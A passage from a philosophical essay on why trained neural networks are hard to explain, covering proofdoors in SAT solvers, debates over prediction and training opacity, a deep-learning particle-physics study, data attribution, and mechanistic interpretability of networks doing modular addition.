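In *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested several such ideas on 766 families of circuit-checking problems. Each family contains 100 formulas, 76,600 in all, covering the same circuit running for one step, two steps, and so on up to 100. Solving time grew in proportion to the number of steps in 333 families, polynomially (faster, but often still manageable) in 268, and exponentially in 148. The researchers could not classify the other 17.

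A good explanation should distinguish the families that stay easy from those that become intractable. The older explanations that Zhang and colleagues tested did not do this. Clustering, for example, was high in both the linear and the exponential families.

Singh and colleagues propose a different idea, which they call a proofdoor. To prove that a formula has no solution, a solver can work through it in chunks and keep only a summary of what the earlier chunks imply for the later ones. An accountant does something similar when checking a ledger year by year and carrying forward only the closing balance. If the summaries stay short and each chunk is fairly simple, the whole proof is short. Singh and colleagues prove that its length is at most of the order of

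n · 3^(w+s) · k · c

where n is the number of variables, k is the number of chunks, and c is the largest number of requirements in any summary. The quantity w measures how tangled each chunk is, and s is the largest number of requirements from one summary that any single requirement in the next depends on.

We can use this formula to answer what-if questions. Doubling the number of chunks doubles the limit on the proof's length, but increasing w by one triples the limit, and increasing w by ten multiplies it by about 59,000. Problems with many simple chunks should therefore be much easier than problems with a few tangled ones. The formula also applies to problems nobody has tried yet.

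Zhang and colleagues looked for proofdoors in their test problems. In the linear families, they found that the solver usually built short summaries as it went. In the exponential families, the sampled summaries grew exponentially. Scrambling the easy formulas led to larger summaries and slower solving.

The explanation is still partial. The theorem about solvers applies to an idealised solver that makes the right guesses, and the experiments cover one kind of circuit problem. Singh and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every family of formulas, whether its proofs stay reasonably short. But the progress came from a new way to describe what solvers do with formulas, rather than from discovering a hidden part. This is good evidence that people can know all the facts about an artefact's parts, and all the relevant facts about the outside world, and still lack an explanation.

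### Whether an explanation has to be shorter

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that a complete list of a network's weights can help explain its output. One of their examples is a network that sorts mammograms into four categories by breast density and agreed with expert assessments 90 per cent of the time in a clinic. To explain why it put an image in a particular category, they would list all the weights and connections and the numbers that represent the image, and add the rule that the network chooses the most probable category. The result then follows by deduction, as Hempel's account of explanation requires.

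Erasmus and colleagues' central claim is that making an explanation more complex does not stop it from being an explanation. If a conclusion follows from three premises, it still follows when someone replaces one of them with a thousand premises that jointly imply it. The longer version is harder to understand, but they hold that whether something is an explanation is separate from whether anyone understands it.

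Räz takes the opposite view. Someone could in principle account for an output by citing the model's entire history, including its training and all of its data, but Räz says this would not be an explanation because nobody could grasp it. For Räz, an explanation has to be grounded in facts and also be something people can grasp. This need not make explanation a matter of individual taste, because Räz leaves the scientific community to decide what people with the right training can grasp. Simon and colleagues make a similar point about theories when they say that a map at the full resolution of the world would be as big as the world and of little use.

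Another objection to the list of weights does not depend on psychology. The deduction explains why the network put this image in this category, but people also want to know why the network is usually right. Erasmus and colleagues propose to explain its accuracy statistically, by citing the training procedure and the training images, which together make accurate outputs probable. This explanation relies on a general law that networks trained in this way on images like these tend to be accurate. The law is true, but it is the regularity that people wanted explained.

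Much of the remaining disagreement is about words. Erasmus and colleagues agree that people often lack a more understandable explanation, and they use "interpretation" for producing one from an explanation people already have. They could accept that engineers lack a *principled* explanation and still insist that engineers have another kind.

A remaining question is whether a principled explanation has to be both shorter and more general. Lillicrap and Kording treat compactness as necessary, at least so far, for what they would call a meaningful understanding. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows just three rules never loses. No similarly short set of rules is known for Go. Instructional books give useful rules, but any small number of them leaves a great deal to learn, and attempts to distil the game into a book have largely failed.

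A short description is not enough to make a system understandable, though. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (2025), a paper on simplicity in models, mentions a formula with one adjustable number that can trace anything from a straight line to the outline of an elephant. Nobody could learn much from that number. Lillicrap and Kording report that engineers had shrunk networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to about 100,000 adjustable numbers, but that the smaller networks were no easier to understand.

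Generality therefore seems to be the essential requirement. Brevity matters because people have to be able to use the explanation, so how brief it must be depends on who they are. A 500-page book would be an acceptable explanation if it let engineers predict what a network would do in new conditions. Räz notes that simplicity has no formal definition, so there may be no sharp line between a long explanation and an inventory.

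### Whether anyone has one

The premise that nobody has such a description is the one most likely to become false, since researchers can already explain parts of some networks. It still seems right for large networks as a whole. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls interpreting networks with billions of parameters an unsolved problem, which fits Beisbart's diagnosis that higher-level descriptions are missing.

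Researchers know some useful regularities. Nguyen mentions that more computing power tends to improve a network's performance, and that a network retrained on new data tends to forget what it learned before. But these regularities typically hold only in closely related settings, whereas the law of gravity covers both a falling apple and the Moon's orbit.

### Higher-level facts are still facts

The main objection to the argument is that its conclusion is much weaker than it sounds. In the network for "exclusive or", one hidden unit counts the inputs that are on. Someone who had the nine numbers but had not noticed this would be ignorant of a fact about the network, just as a pharmacologist may be ignorant of a drug's target. If there are similar undiscovered facts about large networks, engineers' ignorance of them is also ordinary, but at a higher level of description. Ordinary ignorance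 also includes ignorance of undiscovered laws, and a general theory of trained networks might well consist of such laws.

These facts are about the parts, since the counting unit is a part and what it does follows from its weights and its place in the network. If "facts about the parts" includes everything that follows from the list of weights, then the missing description is one of those facts, and the argument's conclusion is false. The conclusion holds only if the phrase is limited to what someone could read directly from the list, such as the value of each weight and which units it connects.

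A better reply looks at how people could come to know the missing fact. Someone halfway through a sudoku does not know which digit goes in the top left corner, but they don't need another clue, because the answer follows from the digits already on the page. If the newspaper had left out some of the printed digits, so that more than one digit could go in that corner, the solver could not work out the answer by reasoning and would have to ask the newspaper.

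The drug's makers are like the reader with missing digits. They cannot work out the drug's target from the pill and the trial results alone, so they have to examine the body. The network's engineers are more like the reader with a complete puzzle. They run experiments, such as switching off a unit to see what changes, but the weights and the input already determine every result, and a being with unlimited powers of calculation could work it out from the printout.

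Unlike the sudoku solver, who knows that the answer will be a digit from one to nine, the engineers often do not know what kind of description they are looking for. For example, researchers could measure how clustered a SAT formula's variables were long before anyone had thought of the concept of a proofdoor. But other scientists have also often had to invent a concept before they could state a law, so this difficulty is not unique to the engineers.

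The remaining difference is in the remedy. Ordinary ignorance of how a drug works calls for information that people do not have, whereas explanatory opacity in the strict sense calls for a useful description of information they already have. This is a difference in kind if we classify ignorance by what would remove it, but not if we ask only whether there is a fact that people do not know. Either way, the difference matters in practice, because a better microscope might help explain the drug, but a more complete record of a network's weights would not help explain the network.

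Many real networks are mixed cases. Explaining the network that examines moles would probably take both a better description of what it computes and new evidence about cancer.

### Complexity as the obstacle

Another objection is that talk of opacity is unnecessary because the real obstacle is complexity. Simon and colleagues say that complexity is the obstacle in deep learning, meaning that training involves many quantities that affect one another, and effects that are not proportional to their causes. On this view, a large language model differs from the nine-number network only in degree.

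Complexity and opacity are compatible, however. "Opacity" means that nobody has an explanation, and complexity may be the reason. Stein and Raidl, for example, trace the opacity of training to its complexity.

Complexity, in the sense of having many interacting parts, does not always prevent an explanation either. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, far more than the number of weights in any network, yet a short formula gives its pressure. The one-number formula that can draw an elephant is about as small as a formula can be, but its number is still hard to interpret. An explanation depends more on whether people can summarise how the parts behave together, and whether anyone has found the summary.

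Lillicrap and Kording, writing mainly about the brain, doubt that learning systems are much like a gas in this respect. Each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life, whereas the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past. They also argue that much of what people know consists of peculiarities that do not follow from any principle, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. A network that deals with balloons as well as people do presumably has to store many such details.

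This partly supports the complexity objection. Insofar as a network works by storing particulars, it resembles a telephone directory, and looking for a principle behind the entries would be a mistake, though engineers might still want to know how it stores the particulars and finds the right ones. Where it handles new cases by general rules, as the "exclusive or" network does when it counts its inputs, there may be a shorter description that nobody has found. The case for a difference in kind is strongest for this part of the network's success.

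### Why the choice of sense matters for novelty

In the broad sense of explanatory opacity, learned systems are not the first artefacts to work without an explanation. *The Disappointing Power of Statistics* points out that steam engines came before thermodynamics, and that vaccination came before immunology by more than a century.

The claim is more plausible in the strict sense. The builders of early steam engines could see every piston and valve, but they did not know the laws that govern heat, so they could not inspect the rules their engines followed. Early vaccines depended on parts of the body that nobody had identified yet. Leaving out such cases makes learned systems look much more unusual.

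Part of that effect comes from the definition, though, because requiring that everything be open to inspection excludes most older examples. SAT solvers still meet the strict definition at least as well as neural networks do, and programmers wrote them by hand. Anyone who thinks that learned systems are new in the strict sense therefore has to show how a trained network differs from a SAT solver, not just from a steam engine.

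## Opacity of the trained network and opacity of its training

Unlike a SAT solver, a network is trained, so people can fail to understand it in two ways. They may not know what the trained network has learned or why it gives the outputs it does, which Stein and Raidl call prediction opacity. They may also not know how training on the data led to the network's weights, or why training behaves as it does, which is learning opacity.

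A thought experiment by the philosopher and computer scientist Anders Søgaard separates the opacity of a trained network from the opacity of its training. A network's random starting weights could, with minuscule probability, be exactly those that training would have reached. This network would be identical to the trained one and equally hard to understand, although it would have no training history. Conversely, someone could know exactly how a network computes "exclusive or" without knowing why gradient descent arrived at that solution.

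Søgaard and the philosopher Florian Boge each draw a similar distinction in their own terms.

| | About the trained network | About its training |
|---|---|---|
| Stein and Raidl | Prediction opacity: not knowing which real-world patterns the network encodes | Learning opacity: not understanding how the weights change during training, or the effects that result |
| Boge | What-opacity: not knowing what the network learned from the data | How-opacity: not knowing how the network's function changes in response to data |
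| Søgaard | Inference-opacity: experts cannot say why, in general, an input leads to an output | Training-opacity: experts cannot say how, in general, the training data led to the weights |

The terms in each column overlap in meaning but are not synonyms. Suppose researchers discover that a network recognises cancerous moles by their uneven borders, but cannot tell which weights detect the borders. They have reduced its what-opacity, but much of its inference-opacity remains. Boge also thinks that only deep networks (those with several layers) have what-opacity, whereas people often attribute inference-opacity to other methods too. Søgaard concludes that, if Boge is right, the two cannot be quite the same.

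The terms for the opacity of training differ more. Søgaard asks only how the data led to the weights. Stein and Raidl also include general puzzles, such as why a network sometimes starts to do well on new examples long after it has fitted its training examples. A researcher could trace every weight to the examples that shaped it and still not know why this happens. Boge's how-opacity seems wider in another way, because he treats it as the same complexity that makes computer simulations opaque, which covers running an algorithm as well as learning.

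### What a network learned from particle collisions

Boge's main example of what-opacity comes from particle physics. Many particles decay too quickly for a detector to register them, so physicists infer them from the particles they decay into. Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson (2014), in *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning*, simulated two kinds of collision and set the task of telling them apart. In one, hypothetical Higgs bosons decay in several steps into two W bosons and two bottom quarks. In the other, which physicists would want to filter out as background, a pair of top quarks decays into the same particles.

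For each collision the researchers had 21 low-level measurements, mainly the momentum and direction of each particle that reached the detector. They also had seven quantities that physicists derive from these measurements, which are the masses of particles that may have existed briefly along the way. If a particle A decays into B and C, its mass follows from

m_A² = (E_B + E_C)² − |p_B + p_C|²

where E is energy and p is momentum, in units that set the speed of light to 1. In collisions that produced the hypothetical bosons, some of these masses cluster around the bosons' masses. In the background they do not.

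Baldi and colleagues trained five-layer deep networks, shallow networks with one hidden layer, and boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees. They tested each method on 500,000 new simulated collisions and scored it by the probability that it ranks a random Higgs collision above a random background one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

| Method | 21 measurements | 7 derived masses | All 28 |
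|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Shallow network | 0.733 | 0.777 | 0.816 |
| Deep network | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.885 |

The derived masses add no new information, because physicists calculate them from the measurements. Supplying them helps only if a network would otherwise have failed to work out something equivalent. They raised the shallow network's score by 0.083 but the deep network's by only 0.005. This suggests that the deep network was already calculating something equivalent to the masses from the measurements, although nobody had programmed it to. It also did much better with the measurements alone than with the masses alone, so it must have been using information that the physicists' seven quantities leave out.

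The difference would matter in a real search, because physicists conventionally require a significance of five standard deviations before they announce a discovery. With 100 Higgs collisions among about 1,000 background ones, Baldi and colleagues calculated an expected significance of 4.9 for the deep network using only the measurements and 3.7 for the shallow network using all 28 inputs. The deep network was not better simply because it had more adjustable numbers. A shallow network with 10,000 hidden units had 300,001 of them, slightly more than the largest deep network listed in that comparison, and still scored only 0.841 on all 28 inputs.

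These scores are indirect evidence of what the network learned, since it could have been using quantities quite unlike masses. Baldi and colleagues found that both networks favoured collisions with masses near the expected values, but the deep network also accepted some with masses far from them. The researchers then trained networks to calculate the seven masses from the measurements. The five-layer network's average squared error was 0.082, only slightly lower than a shallow network's 0.089, so the ability to calculate masses probably does not explain the deep network's lead.

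The result also depends on the problem. In a second task, on hypothetical supersymmetric particles, invisible particles carry away too much information for physicists to reconstruct the masses in the same way. The best deep network scored 0.876 with the low-level measurements and 0.879 with all the inputs, while the shallow network scored 0.867 and 0.875.

Boge describes a later study that tested more directly what a network had learned. Physicists simulated another hypothetical particle and reweighted the collisions so that one chosen quantity no longer helped to distinguish those involving the particle from the background. In one version of the problem, removing information about mass reduced the network to guessing. In another, the network still did somewhat better than chance until the physicists also removed information about the angles at which particles emerged. The physicists learned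 which quantities mattered without examining the weights or following the training. Other researchers had used artificial patterns of dots, whose meaning was irrelevant, to study how information in hidden layers changes during training. Boge concludes that what-opacity and how-opacity are independent, since researchers can reduce either without reducing the other, though he accepts that many studies reduce both.

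In these studies, the physicists knew which quantities to test because they had simulated the collisions themselves. In a search for unknown particles, they might lack the relevant concept, so Boge predicts a gap between discovery and explanation.

### Which properties make a network opaque

Søgaard asks which of five properties of networks are enough to make them opaque. Networks are large, use continuous numbers, and are nonlinear, meaning that their outputs need not change in proportion to their inputs. Nobody assigns meanings to their weights in advance, and engineers train them incrementally, on one small batch of examples after another.

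His test is to take a small model that people agree is transparent, add one of these properties, and see whether the model becomes opaque. If a transparent model already has a property, that property cannot be enough to make a model opaque. He starts with small decision trees and with naive Bayes classifiers, which weigh each piece of evidence separately. A naive Bayes spam filter, for example, learns how often each word occurs in spam and in ordinary mail, then combines those frequencies.

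| Property | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No |
| Continuity | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Uninterpreted parameters | No | No |
| Incremental training | No | Yes, unless the order of the examples cannot affect the result |

The verdicts on continuity and nonlinearity are convincing when each property is considered alone. A small naive Bayes classifier uses probabilities, which are continuous, and a small decision tree is nonlinear. An income tax that starts only above a threshold is also nonlinear, and most people can follow it. But testing one property at a time may miss how the properties work together. Without nonlinear functions, a network reduces to one weighted sum of the inputs for each output, however many layers it has, so extra layers are hard to understand only because of the nonlinear functions between them.

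Søgaard's argument about uninterpreted parameters is weaker. He compares a hidden unit to mass, which combines volume and density into one quantity without making a model opaque. But people already have the concept of mass, so the quantity he adds already has a meaning. Suppose instead that a lending tree tested whether 0.4 times an applicant's age minus 1.7 times the number of their past addresses was above 3. Anyone could follow the tree, but they might not know why that test helped to predict repayment. Søgaard also mentions clustering methods, which people usually consider transparent even though the groups they produce need not match any familiar category. This is better evidence, but understanding how a method forms its groups is different from understanding what the members of a group have in common.

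### Size and its limits

Søgaard argues that size alone can make a model inference-opaque, because nobody can follow a million nested questions or weigh thousands of words in their head. He does not think size alone makes a model training-opaque, since even in an enormous naive Bayes classifier, a person can calculate any one number from the training data, such as the share of spam messages that contain the word "prize".

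Size also makes it harder to tell whether two networks compute the same function. If two hidden units in the same layer are swapped along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the output does not change, because the next layer adds up the same numbers in a different order. Ten different units can be arranged in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders, which give that many different lists of weights for one function. This is less of an obstacle than the number suggests, because the same rule about swapping units covers every order.

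A large model can also have a short explanation. A decision tree that reads 20 switches and reports whether an odd number of them are on needs 2^20, or 1,048,576, end points, because every switch matters on every path. Nobody could take in the whole tree, but "it reports whether an odd number of switches are on" explains what all the end points do together. Size may make a model opaque to someone who only inspects it, as Søgaard's definition requires, but it does not by itself rule out a principled explanation.

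Søgaard also suggests, as a bold hypothesis, that no small model is inference-opaque. *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, gives some reason to doubt this. It is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 adjustable numbers, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers fully explained a network with 10 adjustable numbers and more or less explained one with 32. They also studied one with 432, which is right 95.3% of the time on lists of ten numbers. Despite substantial effort, they could not explain this accuracy, though they identified a few hidden units that track the largest numbers so far.

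ARC's standard is stricter than Søgaard's. It requires an explanation to let someone estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, about as efficiently as by testing the network on random lists. Søgaard could also reply that 432 numbers are already too many to hold in mind. But if "small" means "small enough to understand", his hypothesis can hardly be false.

### Whether the order of examples is enough

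Søgaard considers even a network with two weights training-opaque if engineers train it incrementally. Thousands of examples may have changed each weight, the result may depend on their order, and engineers often do not record that order.

A learning process can depend on the order of its examples and still be easy to explain. One simple learner stores a single number, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each example. Given 4 and then 8, the number moves to 2 and then to 5. Given 8 and then 4, it moves to 4 and stays there. The last example counts for a half, the one before it for a quarter, and so on, however many examples there are.

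If someone loses the record of the order of the examples, people may be unable to work out which ones produced the final number. This is ordinary ignorance that keeping the record would prevent, so incremental training alone does not seem to be enough for opacity in the strict sense. Deep networks pose a harder problem because the effect of each example depends on the values of all the weights when the network receives it.

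### Why training is hard to predict

Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to three properties that training shares with complex natural systems. One is sensitivity to starting conditions. They illustrate it with a model of population growth, x_(n+1) = 4x_n(1 − x_n), in which each generation's size determines the next. A population that starts at 0.51 reaches about 0.530 after ten generations, while one that starts at 0.52 reaches about 0.996.

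For networks, Stein and Raidl focus mainly on the range from which engineers draw the random starting weights. In one experiment they cite, a network learned with one range and failed to learn with another. In a different experiment, the choice of range changed the error on test examples by up to 12 percentage points. Engineers have few principles for predicting such effects, so they often have to guess.

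Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how sensitive training is to a network's exact weights. They made two copies of a network, altered one slightly, and trained both on the same examples in the same order. Early in training, changing as little as one weight reliably led the copies to different solutions. Networks with weights in between the two did worse than either, which showed that the solutions were different. The effect faded rapidly as training went on, and, unlike in a textbook chaotic system, the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially. Wider or shallower networks and a gentler start to training reduced the sensitivity but did not eliminate it.

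Stein and Raidl's next property is feedback. Each weight's step depends on the slope of the loss, which depends on all the other weights, and every step changes the slope again. Feedback occurs even in a network with two weights. Suppose the network multiplies an input of 1 by a weight a and then by a weight b, and the right output is 1. The loss is (ab − 1)², and its slope with respect to a is 2b(ab − 1), so the next change in a depends on b. The next change in b depends on a in the same way. Stein and Raidl argue that such feedback may be why researchers lack a usable mathematical description of how individual weights change in realistic networks. Researchers rely on experiments instead, and generalising from those carries the usual risks of statistical error.

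Training is also sensitive to data. Networks can learn faster or perform better if they see easy examples before hard ones. Stein and Raidl also cite an experiment in which altering one training image, too slightly for a person to notice, changed the resulting network's answers on 16 of 30 test images. Stein and Raidl say it is an open question whether this sensitivity prevents researchers from finding explanations that cover many different data sets.

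Stein and Raidl argue that engineers cannot remove these properties without changing how networks learn. A network that did not respond to its data, for example, would learn nothing from them. They conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible.

### The case for a theory of training

The best reply is that a property that can't be removed can still be explained. The network with weights a and b, for example, has feedback and is sensitive to its starting weights. If both weights start at 0, both slopes are 0 and the weights never change. If both start at 0.1, small steps take them towards 1, and if both start at −0.1, they go towards −1, which gives the same output. A few lines of algebra explain all of this, even though the feedback and the sensitivity remain.

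Realistic networks are much harder, but researchers may not need to predict every weight. The copies that Kwok and colleagues trained ended with different weights but performed similarly, so some results of training are stable even when the weights vary. Simon and colleagues propose the name "learning mechanics" for a mathematical theory of training, which they hope will do for deep learning what physics does for the natural world. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest that a coarser level of description could help. Their argument is strong against predicting individual weights, but much weaker against explaining what training generally achieves.

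Researchers can also now trace the effects of data in a way that weakens the case for training-opacity. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, which they present in *MAGIC* (2025), predicts almost exactly how a network's output would change if engineers left out some of its training examples. The method assigns each example a number, 1 if it is in the training set and 0 if it is not. It then calculates the slope of the output with respect to each of these numbers through the entire training run. If f is the output, w the list of numbers, **1** the list with every example included, and g the list of slopes, then

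f(w) ≈ f(**1**) + g · (w − **1**)

Leaving out the third and seventh examples, for instance, should change the output by about −(g₃ + g₇). *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that one such calculation gives predictions for every possible set of omitted examples, using an amount of compute comparable to training.

To get this accuracy, researchers must fix the starting weights and the order of the examples. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) adds that the method's validity depends on how engineers set up the training, because the calculation needs small changes in the data to have smooth effects. Within those limits, the method answers much of Søgaard's question, at least for the outputs of one run. It does much less to reduce learning opacity in Stein and Raidl's sense, because a list of each example's influence does not explain why training works or what would happen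 from different starting weights.

### Whether evidence supports what the network learned

Someone who understood both a network and its training could still face link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is about. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan compares several models to argue that link uncertainty is a bigger obstacle than opacity.

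Her clearest case is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods, which used two kinds of coin on a checkerboard rather than a network. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours were of the other kind, it moved to the nearest empty square, and the process continued until no coin needed to move. The board ended up segregated, although a coin could stay put with up to 70% of its neighbours of the other kind. Anyone can follow each step, but the model showed only that mild preferences could produce segregation. Researchers took many years to find even limited evidence that such preferences do so in real cities.

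Sullivan then compares three deep networks that she considers equally opaque. One distinguishes melanomas from healthy moles, and doctors already have extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance with cancer. Another, called deep patient, learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people to predict illnesses such as schizophrenia. The evidence linking this model to the diseases it predicts is weaker. It predicted uncomplicated diabetes poorly, possibly because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. This suggests that it was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests.

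The link between a model and the phenomenon it is meant to explain is weakest for a network that guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs of each person, it picked out the gay person in 91% of pairs of men and 83% of pairs of women. The researchers took this as support for the theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But they also noted that the network used signs such as grooming, which are not evidence about hormones. Discovering exactly how the network's weights detected grooming would have helped them understand the network, but would not have given them evidence for the theory.

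Sullivan is right that looking inside a network cannot supply this evidence, but researchers need to know something about what a network uses before they can tell which link to check. She mentions a classifier that separated wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Evidence that wolves and dogs have different faces would not be a reason to trust it. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan allows for this by separating the external problem of whether evidence connects the model to the world from the internal problem of whether researchers have correctly identified what the model relies on. She adds that the evidence should be stronger where a mistake would do more harm. People have used claims about reading character from faces to justify racism and eugenics, so she would demand more evidence for the theory about sexual orientation than for a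 less dangerous one.

For the particle collisions, the internal problem is the harder one. Physicists know why the derived masses separate Higgs collisions from the background, because the simulation follows equations they chose. But they do not know exactly which combinations of measurements the deep network uses. If they applied the network to data from a real collider, they would also need evidence that the simulation matches real collisions in whatever respects those combinations depend on.

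## What can now be explained in trained networks

Physicists cannot say exactly what their collision-sorting network calculates, but researchers have explained some smaller networks almost completely and can explain parts of very large ones. A good explanation of a network should let someone predict how it will behave on new inputs and what will happen if an engineer alters or removes one of its parts. It should also cover most of what the network does, because an explanation that perfectly predicted one per cent of a language model's behaviour could still leave the model's general success unexplained.

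Tests like these are necessary because plausible explanations are easy to produce. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) reports that several popular methods can yield plausible-looking explanations even for networks whose weights are still random. The paper compares this with a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance matches. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives.

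### A network that adds on a circle

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained network by finding the parts and algorithms inside it. One of the field's most complete successes is its explanation of a network that does clock arithmetic. On a 12-hour clock, three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. Addition modulo 113 works the same way with the numbers from 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

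Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It had one attention layer, which combines information from different positions in the input, followed by 512 hidden units. Nobody told the network how to add. When the researchers studied its weights, they found that it used this method:

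1. It turns each number into a point on a circle. For inputs a and b, it stores cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number.
2. It combines these to get cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the corresponding sine. This amounts to turning through the angle for a and then the angle for b.
3. For each possible answer c, it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)). The right answer scores 1, the highest possible value, because a + b − c is then either 0 or 113, which is a whole number of turns.
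4. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the scores, and picks the answer with the highest total.

The network needs several circles because a wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one on any single circle. If all five circles counted equally, three of the candidate answers for 100 + 20 would score as follows.

| Candidate answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
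|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The numbers 7 and 15 are hard to tell apart on the circle for k = 14, because going from 7 to 15 takes almost exactly one full turn. On the circle for k = 35, they are nearly opposite each other.

Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this account. The numbers that represent the inputs formed waves at only six frequencies, five of which mattered later in the network. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. In the last step of the calculation, a weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's actual scores, across every pair of inputs and every candidate answer.

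The strongest evidence came from changing the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except those five reduced it by 70%. The researchers also blocked the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the sines and cosines. This raised the loss from nearly zero to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.73 from guessing at random among 113 answers.

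This explanation therefore does well on all the tests. It gives the right answer for pairs that were not in the training data, predicts which changes will do damage, and covers the whole task. Replacing the network's scores with the cosine formula lowered the loss, so the 5% of variation that the formula misses does not help the network do the task.

It also helped explain a delay in learning known as grokking. The network soon got all its training pairs right but did badly on other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could measure how much it relied on them at each stage of training. The network memorised the training pairs during the first 1,400 passes. The circles then formed gradually until about pass 9,400, with no visible improvement on new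 pairs. Accuracy on those pairs jumped only afterwards, as weight decay (a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights) removed the memorised answers.

The seemingly sudden discovery was mostly a slow change that the test score did not reveal. The researchers still could not predict when the jump would come, and their account did not explain why training finds circles at all. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that gradient descent does not have to discover circles just because they can do modular addition, and tries to derive them from statistics of the training data in two-layer networks. Why training finds circles remains an active question three years after researchers worked out the algorithm.

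### Similar networks with different algorithms

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that small changes in a network's design can change the method it uses for this task. They trained networks to add modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer used the method above, which they call the Clock. When they fixed the attention so that it no longer depended on the input, the network used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

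The Pizza method also places numbers on a circle, but it then averages the points for the two numbers being added. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3, 11 + 2 and 12 + 1 all make 1, and the midpoints of all three pairs lie on one line through the centre of the dial. 6 + 7 also makes 1, and the midpoint of that pair lies on the same line, on the other side of the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by identifying the line closest to the midpoint.

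This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, which is on every line, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although their sum is different. A Pizza network's score for an answer c is roughly

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

and the first factor, which the Clock lacks, falls to zero for opposite numbers. A Pizza network should therefore be less sure of some pairs than others, depending on the distance between the two numbers. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the network with fixed attention to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. With a single circle the network was right only 32.8% of the time, but with three it was right 91.4% of the time, since numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

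The researchers could also move networks from the Pizza method to the Clock by increasing the strength of attention. The switch was fairly sharp, and wider networks needed more attention to make it. The proposed reason is that the Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention makes easy, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary hidden units can supply. This is a good what-if explanation of a difference between networks.

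But many of the networks fitted neither description neatly. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in clean circles, as did between about 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others used lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circular structure a "robust empirical regularity" of modular addition and cites seven studies. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Zhong and colleagues varied the design of their networks and set a strict threshold for calling one circular. Still, finding circles in one network is not enough reason to assume that another has them.

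Whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, under which certain sets of remainders are enough to identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Similarly, each circle narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the circles together leave one. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) uses geometry to argue that the two methods end in the same map from internal positions to answers. If this is right, the general description covers more networks, but it is less useful to an engineer who wants to predict how one network will behave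 without its attention layer.

All of this took a lot of manual work on a task that mathematicians already understood. Nanda and colleagues knew about sines and cosines before they examined the network, but no one has a comparable account of what a language model should calculate.

### Tracing one answer at a time

Some of the geometry reappears in large models. *The world inside neural networks*, from the interpretability research company Goodfire, reports that networks represent days of the week and months of the year as loops. But the main difficulty with a language model is finding meaningful parts. Early researchers looked at single hidden units, called neurons, and were discouraged to find that some responded to unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

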